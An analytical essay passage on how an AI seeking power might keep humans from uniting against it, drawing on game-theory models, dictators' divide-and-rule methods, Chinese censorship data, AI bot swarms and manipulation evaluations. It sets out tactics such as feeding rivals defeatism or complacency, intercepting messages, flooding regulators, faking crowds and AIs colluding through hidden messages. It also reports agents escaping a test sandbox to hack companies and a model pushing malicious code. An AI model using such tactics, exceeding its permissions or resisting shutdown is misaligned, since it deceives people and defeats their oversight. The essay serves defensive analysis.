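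The sides fight a series of battles, each between one part of the human movement and one part of the other. The human movement wins the whole conflict if it gets n victories ahead and loses if it falls m behind. Splitting a movement divides its strength, so a part of the human movement has strength 1/m and faces an opponent of strength s/n. Its chance of winning a battle is 1/(1 + r), where r = sm/n. The chance that the human movement wins overall is then

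q = (1 − r^m) / (1 − r^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) when r is exactly 1. With two opposing parts, the formula gives these results.

| Parts in the human movement | Chance of winning if the opponent is twice as strong | Chance of winning if the opponent is half as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 76% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 6% | 67% |

In this model, dividing a movement makes each part weaker but lets the movement survive more defeats. Against the stronger opponent, a united movement has a 50% chance of winning each battle. A movement split into four has a 20% chance, and being able to survive more defeats does not make up for the difference. Against the weaker opponent, a united movement has an 80% chance of winning each battle, but losing the first one would end it, so a movement split into two does slightly better. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best whenever the opponent is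 strong enough.

Members may refuse to unite even then. Each must give something up now, the benefits of victory come later, and any member can veto the plan. A member agrees only if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by what victory is worth to that member, exceeds what that member gives up.

Against the stronger opponent in the table, a movement that went from four parts to one would raise its chance of winning by about 27 percentage points. If victory is worth 100 to a member and uniting means giving up 15, the member should agree, because the better chance of winning is worth about 27. Park and Tegmark identify five attitudes that would lead the member to refuse. The examples below use made-up numbers to show how each attitude works.

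| Attitude | How the member sees things | What uniting seems worth |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | The future counts for little, so victory is worth only 40 today | 11 |
| Naivety | Losing would do limited harm, so victory is worth only 50 | 14 |
| Collaborationism | The other side's win would be good for me, so victory is worth −20 | −5 |
| Defeatism | The opponent is 20 times as strong, so we lose either way | 1 |
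| Complacency | The opponent is half as strong, so we will probably win anyway | 10 |

Defeatism and complacency are opposite mistakes, but both lead people to do nothing. An AI could therefore encourage one member of an alliance against it to believe it is unstoppable and another to believe it is harmless.

Park and Tegmark's main example of waiting too long is digital artists in 2022. Some saw the new image generators as a threat and wanted to act immediately, while others thought the danger was overblown because the pictures still had obvious flaws. Within a year the pictures had improved greatly, and many artists were losing income. Park and Tegmark also collect public statements by AI leaders that could encourage each attitude if people took them at face value. One that could encourage complacency is Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.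 They acknowledge that such statements don't prove the speakers intended to divide anyone. Many of the speakers probably just believed what they said.

The model describes a political conflict between groups of people, in which the opposing movement consists of companies and their supporters and no AI schemes for power. It can also describe a conflict with an AI, but its assumption that splitting a movement leaves each part weaker fits an AI poorly, because software can be copied without weakening the original if there are enough computers to run both. If the opponent in the table grew from two parts to four, each as strong as before, its total strength would double and a united human movement's chance would fall from 33% to 20%.

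The percentages deserve little weight, since nobody can measure s. The model is more useful for its argument that the value of unity depends on the threat, which gives people who doubt the threat a sensible reason to stay divided. If AI is just another industry to regulate, a trade union and a business lobby have good reason to keep separate organisations. They would combine only once they were convinced that AI was more than that, and by then it might have grown stronger.

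### How human rulers keep opponents apart

Some rulers have stayed in power for decades while impoverishing almost everyone. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, ask why the victims did not unite to remove them. In their model, a ruler taxes two groups of producers, who can depose him if both agree. One group proposes a revolt, and the ruler can make the other group a counteroffer before it answers.

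Suppose farmers and traders would each gain 30 from getting rid of their ruler. If the farmers propose a revolt, the ruler offers the traders 35 to refuse, raising 20 from a punitive tax on the farmers and taking 15 from oil revenue. The traders accept, the revolt fails, and the farmers end up 20 worse off than if they had kept quiet. Since the farmers can foresee this, they never propose a revolt, and the ruler never has to pay the 35. Both groups go on paying high taxes. An observer would see no bribes or punishments and might conclude that people were content.

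Without the oil money, the ruler could offer only 20 and the traders would join the revolt. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore expect such rulers to last longer when they have natural resources or foreign aid to spend, and when their opponents are shortsighted. They also expect a rich, powerful group to be harder to buy off, and suggest that this is why cattle owners in Botswana and sugar planters in Mauritius restrained politicians.

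One of the two historical cases is Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1965 to 1997. He rotated officials constantly so that nobody could build a following. In his first decade, 29 of 212 leading figures went directly from their posts to prison. But prisoners could return to favour. Nguza Karl-i-Bond opposed Mobutu in the 1960s, served as his foreign minister in the 1970s, was sentenced to death for treason in 1977, and became prime minister two years later. By 1981 he was in exile and had written a book about the regime, and by 1985 he was Mobutu's ambassador to the United States. For an ambitious official, waiting for the next reshuffle often looked safer than joining a plot.

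In the model, the ruler's success depends on being able to treat the groups differently and to make his offer after one group has proposed a revolt but before the other has replied. An AI could have both abilities. For example, an AI that managed officials' email and calendars might see a proposal before its recipient did. If the farmers and traders decided whether to revolt in a single meeting, the ruler would have no time to make his offer.

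The two historical cases, Mobutu and the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo, only partly support the idea. Neither relied on divide-and-rule alone. Trujillo had many opponents tortured and killed, and Mobutu could call on Belgian and French troops. An AI that used only social skill would need other people to supply the force. Constantly reshuffling officials also ruined Mobutu's administration, and by 1992 income per person was less than half what it had been at independence. An AI that needed working power stations would put them at risk if it treated its engineers that way.

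A ruler can also keep supporters by making them fear the alternative. *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padro i Miquel, 2006) models countries with strong ethnic divisions and no settled rules of succession. A ruler there can exploit even his own group, because its members expect to do worse if another group's leader replaces him. If each party in a country had its own AI adviser, voters might keep their party's adviser even if they disliked it, because they feared the other party's.

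### What Chinese censors deleted

The Chinese government's censorship shows which kinds of speech it considers dangerous. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected 3,674,698 social media posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software saved each post before the censors read it, then checked repeatedly whether it was still online. The posts covered 85 topics, from a dissident artist to a popular video game, and the censors deleted about 13% of the posts.

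Censors did not delete critical posts more often than others, which suggests that their aim was not to silence criticism. King and his colleagues looked at 87 sudden bursts of discussion, identified the event behind each, and compared the share of posts deleted during the burst with the share deleted at other times. For events that might bring people together, such as protests, the share was 27 percentage points higher during the burst. For government policies it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower. During protests and similar events, censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it.

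Some of the deleted posts had nothing to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation caused a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors deleted much of the discussion. On a local website they removed praise for an environmental activist whom the central government supported, probably because he had a record of organising people. Outside such events, people could write scathing criticism of their leaders without making deletion more likely. Censors did, however, heavily remove pornography and criticism of themselves.

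These results fit the theory of common knowledge, since readers can learn from news of a protest what others are prepared to do, and not just what one person thinks, as with a complaint. The study shows what the government feared, but it does not show whether deleting the posts prevented protests. It also could not measure self-censorship, automatic keyword blocking or the threat of arrest, which King and his colleagues think may affect the most sensitive discussions. The data predate the current Chinese leadership.

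An AI in power might make the same distinction and leave its critics alone. People who could complain freely about the AI might take that as proof that they could still remove it. But censorship on the Chinese scale would require control of the websites, which social skill alone does not provide. In 2011 it also required a large workforce, because people read the posts by hand, and individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors. Language models can now do most of that reading.

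### Favours, suspicion and delay

An AI without a secret police could still use milder versions of these methods. It could give benefits to people who stay out of a coalition, as the exclusive contracts in the ten-government example do. This reverses Olson's remedy, in which a union rewards people for joining. Such benefits work best on people already inclined to let others take the risk. They also cost money, and nothing prevents someone from taking them and changing sides later.

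Spreading suspicion takes fewer resources, and it need not involve lies. Park and Tegmark describe Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter organisation created by packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola. In its advertisements, the organisation told people that they caused pollution and could stop it. According to Park and Tegmark, this divided environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter immediately from those who thought litter was a distraction from the amount of packaging that companies produced. Both sides were sincere and the litter was real. They might have disagreed without the campaign, so it is hard to say how much difference it made.

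People who worry about AI already have a similar disagreement. Some want to concentrate on present harms, such as lost jobs, and others on future dangers, such as a takeover. An AI could try to keep the two groups apart by helping each make its best case against the other, and every argument it supplied might be a good one.

Delay can weaken a coalition because members retire, lose elections or run out of money, and each postponed meeting gives someone time to reconsider. Delay also helps an AI that is becoming more capable or less dependent on human workers. After the 2020 US election, coordinated activists sent local election offices so many public records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite this as an example of how easily people can overload an office that is legally required to respond. AI makes this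 even easier, because one person can now produce thousands of different, plausible submissions for almost nothing.

If a regulator were investigating an AI system, a flood of submissions could delay it by months. The regulator could use AI to sort them, but whoever controlled the sorting would then influence which complaints officials read. That would be a serious problem if the regulator used the system it was investigating. Delay alone would do limited damage, because an agency that knows it is under attack can extend a deadline or put urgent cases first.

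### Invented crowds

People judge whether others will act partly by what they see online, and AI can now fill a forum with fake users. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes *swarms* of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities and memories over time and pursue a common goal while varying their wording. The accounts adjust to how people respond and need little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same message, which made them easier to spot.

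Schroeder and colleagues emphasise the danger of a false consensus. If apparently unrelated people in several communities say the same thing, readers take it as evidence of what their peers believe, and many will move towards that view. A swarm could also tell each community a different story, making it harder for them to find common ground. An AI trying to prevent a strike would mainly aim to create an impression of apathy, so that people who were willing to join thought nobody else was. If it added ten invented members to a professional forum with 40 active ones, they would make up a fifth of the apparent membership.

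Swarms could also harass real people, who might withdraw from public life before anyone established that the abuse was artificial. In Granovetter's crowd, losing the first or second person to act hinders collective action far more than losing someone who would join only after 80 others had, and the people who speak up first are also the easiest to find.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which concerns African politics, adds that operators could give each invented person cultural and political cues that readers would recognise as their own group's, so that the person's opinions would seem to come from a neighbour. Like most of what Schroeder and colleagues describe, this is a plausible scenario that nobody has yet documented in full.

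A simulation suggests that the accounts would need very little direction. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) compared AI agents that shared only a goal, agents that also knew who their teammates were, and agents that discussed strategies and voted on them. Agents that knew their teammates but never discussed strategy coordinated about as well as those that planned together, so investigators might find no orders to intercept. Investigators could still look for accounts that behave too similarly, since the coordinated agents kept sharing the same material, but Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to learn to vary their habits.

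Past campaigns give reason to doubt that all this would work. When Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human operators were slow and expensive, and that AI removes those limits. But the Russian accounts also failed to reach most people, as did the AI-run operations that OpenAI reported in 2024. A swarm would probably do better in a small community, where a few dozen readers matter and a regular contributor soon becomes familiar.

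Exposing a swarm may not undo the harm. Some operators might welcome exposure, because it teaches people that anyone they meet online could be fake. Real people can also be accused of being bots. Consider a general who is already unsure whether others would support him in removing the AI. He reads 5,000 messages in favor of removing it, then learns that an unknown number of them came from software. Even if 4,900 were genuine, he can no longer use any of them to judge how much support he would have, and he is less sure of it than before.

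Schroeder and colleagues mention some developments that could limit the damage. People are becoming more sceptical of unverified posts, and some are moving to smaller groups or relying more on accountable news outlets. Platforms lose money if users leave in disgust, so they have a reason to intervene, though perhaps only enough to keep those users.

### Slower damage to shared reasoning

Persuasion technology could weaken collective action even if no AI was trying to. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Persuasion Tools* (2020), which he labels speculation, considers what would happen if such tools kept improving. It opens with a scenario by the writer Wei Dai, in which anyone can enter a conclusion and an audience and get the arguments for that conclusion most likely to convince that audience. Kokotajlo thinks people's ability to reason together will get worse, but not massively, because the tools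 will improve slowly and defences will improve as well.

Another quotation at the start of the essay describes one way this could happen. If arguments become dangerous to listen to, sensible people may stop listening and judge a speaker by whether he seems to be on their side. That protects each of them from manipulation, but it makes broad coalitions harder to build. The general and the union leader come from groups that have little in common, and one of them has to convince the other with reasons. If the general has learned to distrust every clever argument from outside the army, he will also distrust a true one from the union.

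The experiments and field studies of AI persuasion since 2020 are consistent with Kokotajlo's forecast of gradual change. But they measured individual opinions, so they could not show whether groups had become worse at reaching agreement. That was Kokotajlo's concern, and it is not obvious how to measure it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that everyday AI assistants could affect shared reasoning in two opposite ways. If most people consult a few similar models, their views may drift towards whatever those models say by default. Assistants may instead adapt to each user and confirm what that person already believes. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger, and that both could occur together.

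For people who need to act together, flattery seems worse than similar views. Flattery would leave the general and the union leader each more certain of their old complaints about the other, while similar views could even make it easier for them to cooperate. But if the models they both consulted belonged to the AI they needed to remove, they might agree that it should stay.

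## Would people unite, and would AIs?

The best objection to this scenario is probably that a shared danger can turn enemies into allies. The AI depends on its opponents being divided, but if they saw that it was taking power from all of them, they would have a strong reason to unite. The general might then trust the union leader, and the AI's favours and rumours might stop working.

### When a common threat brings people together

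In August 1939 Stalin made a pact with Hitler, and the two divided Poland. For almost two years the Soviet Union sold Germany grain and oil while Germany conquered much of Europe. Stalin ignored repeated warnings of a German invasion and joined forces with Britain only after it began in June 1941. Hitler had been a threat to both Britain and the Soviet Union the whole time, but until the invasion Stalin was gaining from the pact.

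Governments moved faster to protect the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals responsible, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. People wanted to avoid more skin cancer, and DuPont, the largest manufacturer of the chemicals, expected to sell substitutes. Climate change has been much harder to deal with, partly because it harms some countries far more than others and because oil producers would lose a lot if the world stopped burning oil.

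A threat is therefore most likely to unite people who recognise it, expect to suffer in similar ways and have little to gain from it. People in the invented story see the AI adviser as a system that gives good advice, not as such a threat. The harm is in the future and hard to picture, while the pensions, wage guarantee and river rights already benefit particular groups. Park and Tegmark's result that unity is best against a strong enough opponent is little help to people who don't think they have an opponent.

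People an AI had kept divided could unite against it overnight if it made a mistake. If a newspaper published a log of the AI lying to a general about a union, for example, the general and the union would learn publicly and at the same time that they had been dealing with the same liar. The objection that people would unite against an AI is much stronger if they have caught it lying than if they merely distrust it.

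A common enemy can also help the AI. If a hostile neighbour had a powerful AI of its own, the prime minister could argue that switching hers off would leave the country defenceless. Cortés's local allies made a similar choice when they sided with him, a dangerous stranger, against the Aztecs.

### The industry asks for limits

People organised over AI on a new scale in 2026, partly because of an incident that resembled a small version of the threat. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Semafor reported that Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training the model involved.

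A week later, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They explained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, which probably made the letter easier to sign. It had 1,171 signatories in one early count and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

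Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do. If that is right, a letter can achieve little by itself, because a company that promised to slow down would gain by breaking its promise. But some companies might prefer to slow down as long as the others did too. They would then be in an assurance game, like the general and the union leader, and it would help them to know what the others preferred. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

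Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had already used this theory of divide and conquer in an open letter about military AI. They accused the US Department of War of trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that its rival would accept the department's terms. The strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

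At 10 a.m. on 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace AI development. By 7 p.m., Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed it, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, but he had not joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown. In May, he, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks had helped talk President Trump out of signing an executive order on AI, according to Fortune (2026). The day's events resembled Granovetter's crowd, in which each person who joins makes it easier for the next to join.

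Endorsing an essay is easy, though. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. This was a fair test, and the companies have partly passed it. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that both agreed to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). That is a real sacrifice in a race this close, but it is far from stopping.

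Some opponents have a lot to lose from a slowdown. Axios estimated that about 40% of the stock market depended on the AI boom. Others object on principle. Zuckerberg argued that superintelligence should not belong to a few institutions. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, organised a letter defending models that anyone can download, and OpenAI and Google signed it even though many of their staff signed the letter on pacing. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) describes the competing statements. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, agrees that the race is dangerous but doubts that the company winning it should set the pace. Amodei himself accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

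At the end of November the leaders repeated their appeal, and Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block the training or release of a model. He now argued that only a law, the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, could make every company comply. Sacks replied that big companies could absorb the cost of such rules but small ones could not. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks since the September essay without a new law or any real enforcement, though the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Many of the people who best understood the danger had publicly agreed that it existed but still could not bind themselves or their rivals.

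### What voters did

In a September poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). But when asked in another poll to name the issue that mattered most to their vote in the midterms, fewer than 0.5% of people named AI or data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). Evidently, people may not prioritise a threat even when they think it could kill them.

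Voters have acted against data centres, which they can see from their homes and blame for their electricity bills. More than 30 ballot measures to restrict them passed in November, as Hashim (2026) notes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. A voter did not need to believe in an AI takeover to support one of these measures. If a broad coalition against AI takeover ever forms, many of its members may have joined for other reasons, and a deal on electricity prices might lead them to leave.

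The industry's money also won it little goodwill. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the quarter before the election, while funds that support AI safety were growing (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million on the midterms and lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided (White, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026). However, these groups had backed many Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere.

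Commentators disagree about how much AI influenced the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victory partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, and the poll supports him. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the winners to divide over AI because they are very different kinds of Democrat and agree on little.

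All this organising was about companies and government policy. The people involved did not face an AI that read their messages, offered them private deals or lied to each of them about the others. Their campaigns show that concern about AI can spread quickly among employees and voters who would not normally work together, but are much weaker evidence about how people would fare against a hostile AI, which could interfere while people were still trying to agree.

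### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some people have organised to keep an AI running. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o, which many users found warmer, from ChatGPT. Users protested on Reddit and X under the slogan #keep4o, and some cancelled their subscriptions. One told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within about a day, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

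In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though with hundreds of millions of users that could have been several hundred thousand people. About 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it, and supporters filled the live chat with complaints when Altman appeared on a talk show. This time OpenAI did not give way. It had better replacements to offer and was facing lawsuits that blamed GPT-4o for suicides and mental breakdowns.

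There is no sign that GPT-4o planned any of this. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, and some users became so fond of it that they defended it without being asked. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off could encourage such feelings deliberately, but it might already have defenders without doing so.

These defenders would not need to be a majority. Olson's theory implies that a small group with a lot at stake will often organise better than a large group whose members each care a little. Suppose a government wanted to withdraw an AI companion used by 2% of voters. If half of those users voted against the government because of this and hardly anyone else changed their vote, the government would lose about 1% of voters, which could decide a close election. Some people might also come to believe that switching an AI off was wrong in itself, and they would not accept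 a better model as compensation.

The GPT-4o case also shows the limits of such a campaign. It succeeded when giving in was easy for OpenAI, but failed once the company had prepared. OpenAI could have turned the model off at any time, and nobody had told users that GPT-4o was about to seize power. Many of them would presumably have felt differently given good evidence that it was. The danger is greater when the evidence is doubtful, because people who love an AI will be the slowest to believe it and may try to persuade others to doubt it too.

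### Would AIs stay united?

AIs may also have trouble acting together. If their goals differed, people might play them off against each other, for example by rewarding one for catching another in a lie. The forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) Its historical examples are oligarchs who fear each other but exploit the same population, and rival colonial powers that divided up land that belonged to other people.

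It attributes this to the powerful talking to each other more than they talk to the weak. For example, a villager whose land two rival empires want might offer to help one of them trap the other. But the empires' envoys meet each other far more often than either meets her. One empire would soon use her offer as leverage in their talks, the offer would become an open secret, and the two empires would finally make a deal that leaves her out. Similarly, AIs could exchange thousands of proposals in the time a human committee takes to arrange a meeting, perhaps by hiding messages in ordinary text.

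The post also describes two more exotic ways for superintelligent AIs to cooperate. They might reason so similarly that each could predict, without any contact, what the others would do. Or they might jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of all their goals, and inspect its code to make sure none of them had cheated. The author finds both plausible but unnecessary to the argument. They are also of little use to the AI in this scenario, which is good with people but may understand its own code no better than its developers do.

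The best reply is that any member of the conspiracy could gain by informing on the others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten AIs plan to take power and share a prize of 100 equally. If the plot has a 50% chance of success and failure is worth nothing, each can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5. If people offer 6 to any AI that exposes the plot, an AI does better by informing when it thinks the chance that they will believe it and pay is above 5 ÷ 6, or about 83%. With twenty plotters and the same chance of success, each can expect only 2.5, so a chance above about 42% is enough. Adding members may make a plot stronger, but it also gives each member less reason to stay loyal.

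People have an advantage in making such offers because they have courts and a reputation for upholding contracts. AIs that plan to break the law together cannot sue each other for breaking their agreement, though they could still enforce it if each kept enough independent power, such as its own data centres, to punish a cheat. The human offer has value only if AIs can legally own what people promise them, and an AI with very large ambitions might want more than anyone would be willing to give.

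It may be harder to decide whether to believe an AI that informs on another. Most people would believe a recording of an AI arranging to copy itself to a secret server, but they might not believe a complicated accusation about its hidden aims, especially if the accused AI made an equally complicated accusation in return. An AI could also accuse an honest rival to get rid of it. A general advised by both would then hear each call the other a traitor, which is a familiar way of dividing people.

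A commenter on the post expects a different split, in which AIs that care at least partly about people would naturally join with them and the rest would form an opposing alliance, much as the democracies in the Second World War had more in common with each other than Germany and Japan did. This requires some of the AIs to have fairly good aims. If one flaw in common training methods gave them all bad aims, people would have no AIs to join with.

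### One AI, many copies or many rivals

A single AI has no other system that can inform on it, and it never has to share power. But defeating it would end the threat, so its opponents would have a clear target.

Many copies of one model can work in thousands of offices at once and can usually expect each other to want the same things. But if each copy cared about its own survival instead of a shared goal, the copies would be rivals despite their identical personalities. A proven lie by one copy would also discredit all the others and warn people in many countries at the same time.

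If there were many rival AIs, some might inform on others, and people could choose between suppliers. But the rivalry could also make people more divided. If every party, company and army had its own AI adviser, each might warn its users about the others, and the users would be right to listen. People are probably safest with several independent AIs, at least some of which have good aims, and with human institutions that can compare what the AIs report.

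### Using AI to find common ground

AI might also help the general and the union leader agree. The best-known test of this is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2024. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through open discussion.

People in small British groups each wrote down a private opinion on political questions. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system treated the predicted rankings as votes to choose the draft with the broadest support. The members then criticised that draft, and the system used their criticisms to write a new version.

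More than 5,700 people took part in the research. They preferred the AI's statements to those written by participants acting as mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose afterwards by about eight percentage points. The AI's revised statements gave noticeable weight to dissenters' criticisms rather than simply siding with the majority. An online citizens' assembly, with a sample chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

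A 56% preference is a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals. The system also did not check facts, so a group could unite around something false. Above all, the participants only had to agree on a text. The general and the union leader may already agree that the AI should be removed, but each needs to know that the other will act, and a well-written joint statement would not give them that assurance unless both had to sign it publicly.

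Larger projects have followed. In early 2025 almost 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used an online platform to vote on thousands of ideas for their city's future, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. More than 2,000 of the ideas were each supported by at least 80% of those who voted on them. The participants were volunteers and many proposals were about local matters such as traffic, so agreement was far easier to reach than it would be on an arms treaty. But the results showed people how much they agreed on, which is useful to anyone who wrongly thinks few others share their views.

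The forum post *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* is much more optimistic about such tools. It argues that hardly anyone wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, the cause will probably be bad reasoning, bad institutions or failed cooperation. AI could help with all three. Past some level of competence, society could avoid disasters of its own making indefinitely, and could delay building superintelligence until it knew how to do so safely. The post suggests that using AI to make society more competent might deserve higher priority than technical alignment work, but concedes that the required level of competence may be very high and that governments may not adopt the tools.

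One commenter replies that somebody in 1980 would have expected the internet to do more for cooperation than today's chatbots, but that its effects turned out to be mixed. Another, who was online in the early 1990s, remembers the internet as surprisingly cooperative and thinks the decline began when companies started to maximise the time people spent on their sites. The post's author expects current AI to make things both better and worse by default, but sees some possible advantages over the internet. The dangers are pressing enough to motivate people, including the heads of AI companies, who worry more about catastrophe than the average head of a social media company does. AI may also be easier to steer because few people control it at present. The tools could do a lot of good even if only a few powerful decision-makers used them.

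Another commenter asks why the tools would not produce a few hostile factions, each harmonious inside and wrong about something important. This seems the more serious worry for this scenario. A tool that helped the army's officers agree among themselves, and the union's members likewise, could leave each group more united but further from the other. The Habermas Machine suggests an answer, because it worked on groups whose members disagreed, but somebody first had to bring those people together.

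Trust is also a problem. A commenter who is optimistic about future AI mediators points out that it may be hard to build one that people can see isn't helping its developer. The general and the union leader would need a mediator that neither of them controlled and that had no connection to the AI they wanted to remove. If it were connected to that AI, they would be telling their opponent what it would take to keep them from uniting.

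## Rules and institutions that would make the route harder

An AI that seeks power through people has to persuade some of them, hold office or control someone who does, make agreements that last, and keep its opponents from coordinating. Rules can make each step harder. Many already exist, though most were written to deal with fraud, monopolies or unreliable suppliers.

### Testing models for manipulation

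A company can test a model for manipulation before releasing it, and add safeguards if the model does too well. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for this in September 2025. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. Models should reach a separate alert threshold first, giving the company time to study the risk and plan its response. Once a model has crossed the main threshold, internal reviewers must accept a written safety case before its public release.

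As of late 2026, Google DeepMind still labels its threshold for manipulation "exploratory". It recommends weaker protection against theft for a model that reaches this threshold than for one that greatly speeds up AI research, partly because manipulation does its harm slowly and society can defend itself. This reasoning is fair for propaganda, which people can answer, but less convincing for binding agreements, which can do harm slowly and still be very hard to reverse.

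The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. A separate part covers models that might undermine human control, but its thresholds are for stealth, awareness of surroundings and AI research, not social skill. Neither part might therefore cover an AI that manipulates people for its own ends. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that was given a cybersecurity challenge that summer. The model went beyond what its testers had allowed and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

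*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed public test of this kind. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, in one version and not to deceive anyone in another. A control group read one-sided information cards.

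In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. The researchers detected no difference in how well the two versions changed minds about policy, and both did better than the cards. On investments, both versions also made people more willing to stake a small bonus on their choice. The model did worst on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view that people already held.

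How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict its success, so a company that only counted such tactics could miss its most persuasive model. This fits earlier evidence that AI persuades mainly by supplying facts. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one country may not apply in another. Researchers cannot ethically talk people into real harm, so the stakes were low. The funds and supplements were invented, and nobody could lose more than a few pounds. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking, and a threshold based on poor measurements will be unreliable. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's Helen King (2026) says the company will next study audio, video and AI agents.

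Other developers now test for manipulation too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers manipulation at length and includes testing by outsiders. Its chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation.

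A model's willingness to manipulate matters as well as its ability. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 several leading models almost always agreed to argue for conspiracy theories. Newer versions of GPT and Claude had improved, but Gemini had got worse, although Google was the only one of the three developers with a manipulation threshold.

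### OpenAI's exit and the European code

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from Google DeepMind. OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. At the highest risk level, a model could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. The AI in the invented story might never have shown that ability, since it offers people deals that benefit them individually.

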